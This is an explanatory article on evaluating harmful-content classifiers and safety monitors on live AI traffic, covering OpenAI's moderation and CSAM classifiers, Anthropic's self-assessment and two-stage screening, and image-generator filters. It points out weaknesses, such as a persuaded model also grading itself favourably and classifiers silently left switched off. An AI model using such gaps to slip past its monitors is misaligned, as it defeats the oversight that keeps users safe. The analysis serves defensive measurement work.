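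Recall depends on how many harmful items the classifier didn't flag, and the obvious way for an operator to estimate that number is to review a random sample of unflagged items. In the first example, 220 harmful items remain among 989,230 unflagged ones, so reviewers would read about 4,500 items for each harmful one they found. If they read 45,000 and found ten, the 95% confidence interval for recall would still be about 66% to 88%.

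Reviewers could save time by checking mainly items just below the threshold, but they would then learn little about harmful items with very low scores. For example, the guard model in MOOD gave low scores to nearly all the insecure code. Calculating AUPRC on live traffic requires the same missing labels, because the curve covers thresholds below the one in use.

### Training on OpenAI's own traffic

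Markov and colleagues give an early account of building a classifier for live traffic. They trained the same model on three collections of data and tested each version on items from OpenAI's traffic. The smallest collection had about 90,000 examples from public sources. They then added 69,000 synthetic examples, and finally 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic. These are the AUPRC values:

| Training data | Mean of eight categories | Sexual content | Hate | Self-harm |
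|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.38 | 0.698 | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.46 | 0.726 | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| Public, synthetic and live | 0.71 | 0.943 | 0.843 | 0.621 |

The mean is over categories of harm, not datasets. All three versions were tested on the same items, so base rates can't explain the rise. The amount of data isn't a good explanation either, because the live examples added 0.26 to the mean, while a slightly larger number of synthetic examples added only 0.07. The live examples matched the test items in both content and labelling rules, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

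The test set had only about 5,500 items. In a random sample of the traffic, 0.09% of items involved self-harm and 0.03% involved hateful threats, so a random test set of that size would include about five examples of self-harm and two of hateful threats. Either the test set had a larger share of harmful items than the traffic, in which case live precision would be lower than these results imply, or the scores for the rarest categories are based on only a few examples.

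Markov and colleagues used active learning to find rare harms worth labelling. In active learning, the current classifier helps choose what people label next. They first trained a classifier on 6,000 public examples. Then, in each of three rounds, they ran the classifier on 500,000 items of live traffic, picked about 2,000 of them for labelling, and retrained the classifier with the new labels.

The selection mixed random items, items with high scores in some category, and items with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the selected items were harmful, compared with 3.4% under purely random selection. The share of hateful threats rose 22-fold, from 0.03% to 0.67%, though the lower figure represents only two of some 6,000 random items. The mix also improved AUPRC more than random selection did in every category. The random items are important because the other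 two methods can't find harm that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

Unlabelled traffic turned out to be useful too. In what the researchers call domain adversarial training, a second network, the critic, tries to tell public text from live text by the classifier's internal features. The classifier learns to recognise harm while making the critic's task difficult. Training minimises

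L_c + λ max L_d, with L_d = | mean critic output on public text − mean critic output on live text |,

where L_c is the ordinary classification loss, the maximum is over possible critics, and λ is 0.01. With 100,000 unlabelled live items, this raised mean AUPRC from 0.38 to 0.53 for the version trained on public data. Once the training data included labelled live examples, it raised the mean only from 0.71 to 0.73. Fomin gained just 0.4 points of accuracy from a similar method, but in leave-one-dataset-out testing the classifier gets no text from the new source, labelled or not.

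Before release, testers also found that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets.

### OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Its model card, which describes how the classifier works and performs, separately covers offline tests on labelled images, online tests, and trials by partner companies (OpenAI, 2026). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting hotline, gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing.

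ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says the card also explains why precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on held-out images. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the release. The base rate alone could produce a large difference. Many platforms also compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. If they do this first, the classifier receives traffic containing even less abuse, and nobody has verified the material that remains.

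For the online test, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that its flags would be about twice as likely to be correct. The last figure follows from the other two, since finding the same number with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. These estimates don't determine absolute precision, which could have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 77%.

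This comparison doesn't require knowing how much abuse the traffic contained. If there are P abusive images, and the two classifiers find TP_new and TP_old of them, the ratio of their recalls is

(TP_new / P) / (TP_old / P) = TP_new / TP_old.

P cancels, so the new classifier's recall is about the same as the old one's, whether that is 95% or 50%. This comparison is more useful than a difference in AUPRC to an operator deciding whether to switch, because it directly gives the change in reviewers' workload.

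The partners' results measure three different things, so they don't contradict each other and averaging them would be meaningless. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is precision at a high threshold on fal's traffic. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's banning rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for only one kind of material.

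Offline tests can reveal failures that reviewing live flags would not. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight the card's results by race. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Base rates can't explain this difference in recall. The classifier may be worse at ranking images tagged as Black, or may give them lower scores overall.

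On live traffic, the operator would have no record of which images the classifier missed. A group with low recall would appear in fewer reports, and the operator might conclude that there was less abuse to find. ROOST says the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic uses a stronger classifier as a substitute for human labels when it tests self-assessment, a method in which its chatbot Claude judges its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude answers with a brief assessment. This covers:

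- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- the kind of harm
- a priority for human review
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

The method takes little compute because the system has kept its computations from the conversation, so Claude only needs to process the instruction and write a few words.

At a 1% FPR, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If the stronger classifier flagged one conversation in a thousand, the precision of self-assessment measured against it would be about 7%, as in the earlier example. The priority scores should make the false positives more manageable, since reviewers can start with the most urgent cases.

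The 78% is a rate of agreement with a stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one, self-assessment catches at least 62% of all harmful conversations (0.78 × 0.80) and at most 82%, depending on how many it catches that the stronger classifier missed. If the stronger classifier does flag harmless conversations, some of the 22% on which the two disagree may be the stronger classifier's errors.

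The false positives are uncertain for the same reason. When self-assessment flags a harmful conversation that the reference classifier missed, the comparison counts the correct flag as a false positive. This may well happen, because Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. It also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. A benchmark can't provide this kind of evidence, because it contains only the harms its makers knew to include and labelled correctly.

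Because the same model writes the replies and judges the conversation, a user who persuades Claude that a harmful project is legitimate may also get a favourable assessment. Human labels for a sample of conversations in which Claude complied would help measure how often this happens.

Both users and their methods change. Anthropic found in September 2026 that attacks using AI had spread from state groups to criminals and hacktivists. An operator can retrain a conventional classifier when traffic changes, as DriftGuard does, but needs new labels each time. Self-assessment is supposed to improve whenever Claude improves.

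### Written policies and trained classifiers

Policies also change over time. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that takes a written policy as input, on the OpenAI Moderation set from 2022. It used its internal policies for the test and had to adapt one of them to account for later changes. An operator can edit the policy for this kind of model without collecting new labels.

The more convenient approach can be less accurate. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform the model when it reasons directly from the policy. OpenAI suggests a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It publishes no scores for such classifiers, so we don't know how large their advantage is. But the finding is consistent with the experiment by Markov and colleagues,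 in which 60,000 labelled live examples made a large difference.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss-safeguard with Safety Reasoner, a similar model that it uses internally, and with general models. The results are in per cent:

| Model | Correct on every policy, internal test | F1 on OpenAI Moderation | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
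| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

Safety Reasoner leads the 20B safeguard model by almost nine points on the internal test and by less than two on ToxicChat, but does not lead on OpenAI Moderation. The internal test magnifies small differences because it gives each model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right on all of them. With ten policies and independent errors, Safety Reasoner's 52.2% would correspond to 93.7% accuracy per policy and the 20B model's 43.6% to 92.0%, a difference of less than two points, similar to the one on ToxicChat.

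### Screening in two stages

Reasoning about every item takes too much time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what Safety Reasoner should check. Anthropic has a comparable system for Claude, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. A flag from the first classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the first classifier can have a higher FPR without annoying users.

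Suppose the cheap classifier has 95% recall at a 5% FPR, and the accurate one has 90% recall at a 1% FPR. Out of a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful:

| | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier alone | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Accurate classifier alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Both in sequence | 855 | about 500 | 63% |

Using both classifiers misses 45 harmful exchanges that the accurate classifier would have caught alone, but removes about 95% of its false alarms. This assumes that the two make independent errors. In practice, the accurate classifier will probably flag more than 1% of the harmless exchanges that reach it, because the first classifier has already flagged them as harmful.

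An ordinary benchmark can be misleading for both classifiers. The accurate second classifier should be tested on the exchanges that the low-compute first classifier forwards, since it never receives the rest. The first should be judged by its recall at an FPR of several per cent, whereas AUPRC gives most weight to errors at the top of the ranking.

### Changes elsewhere in the system

A classifier's recall can fall because the model it monitors has changed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the filters around an image generator. The test used prompts designed to produce images that break OpenAI's rules. The generator has an ordinary mode and a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before generating an image.

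| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by either filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Rule-breaking images missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In thinking mode, the generator turns many harmful requests into safe images. The remaining violations probably come from less obvious requests, which are also harder for the filters to catch. Combined recall falls by almost nine points, which on its own would make the system look less safe, but the share of images that break the rules and get past the filters hardly changes.

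These results don't come from live use, and OpenAI notes that the prompts don't represent its traffic. The labels are the consensus of ten judgements of each image by another model, so violations that both this model and the filters fail to detect don't count as misses. OpenAI also ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode to collect enough violations, so some of the 464 rule-breaking images may be near-duplicates.

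A classifier can also fail because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Recall on this traffic was zero, however well the classifiers ranked test prompts. A setting intended for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so finding harmful exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts.
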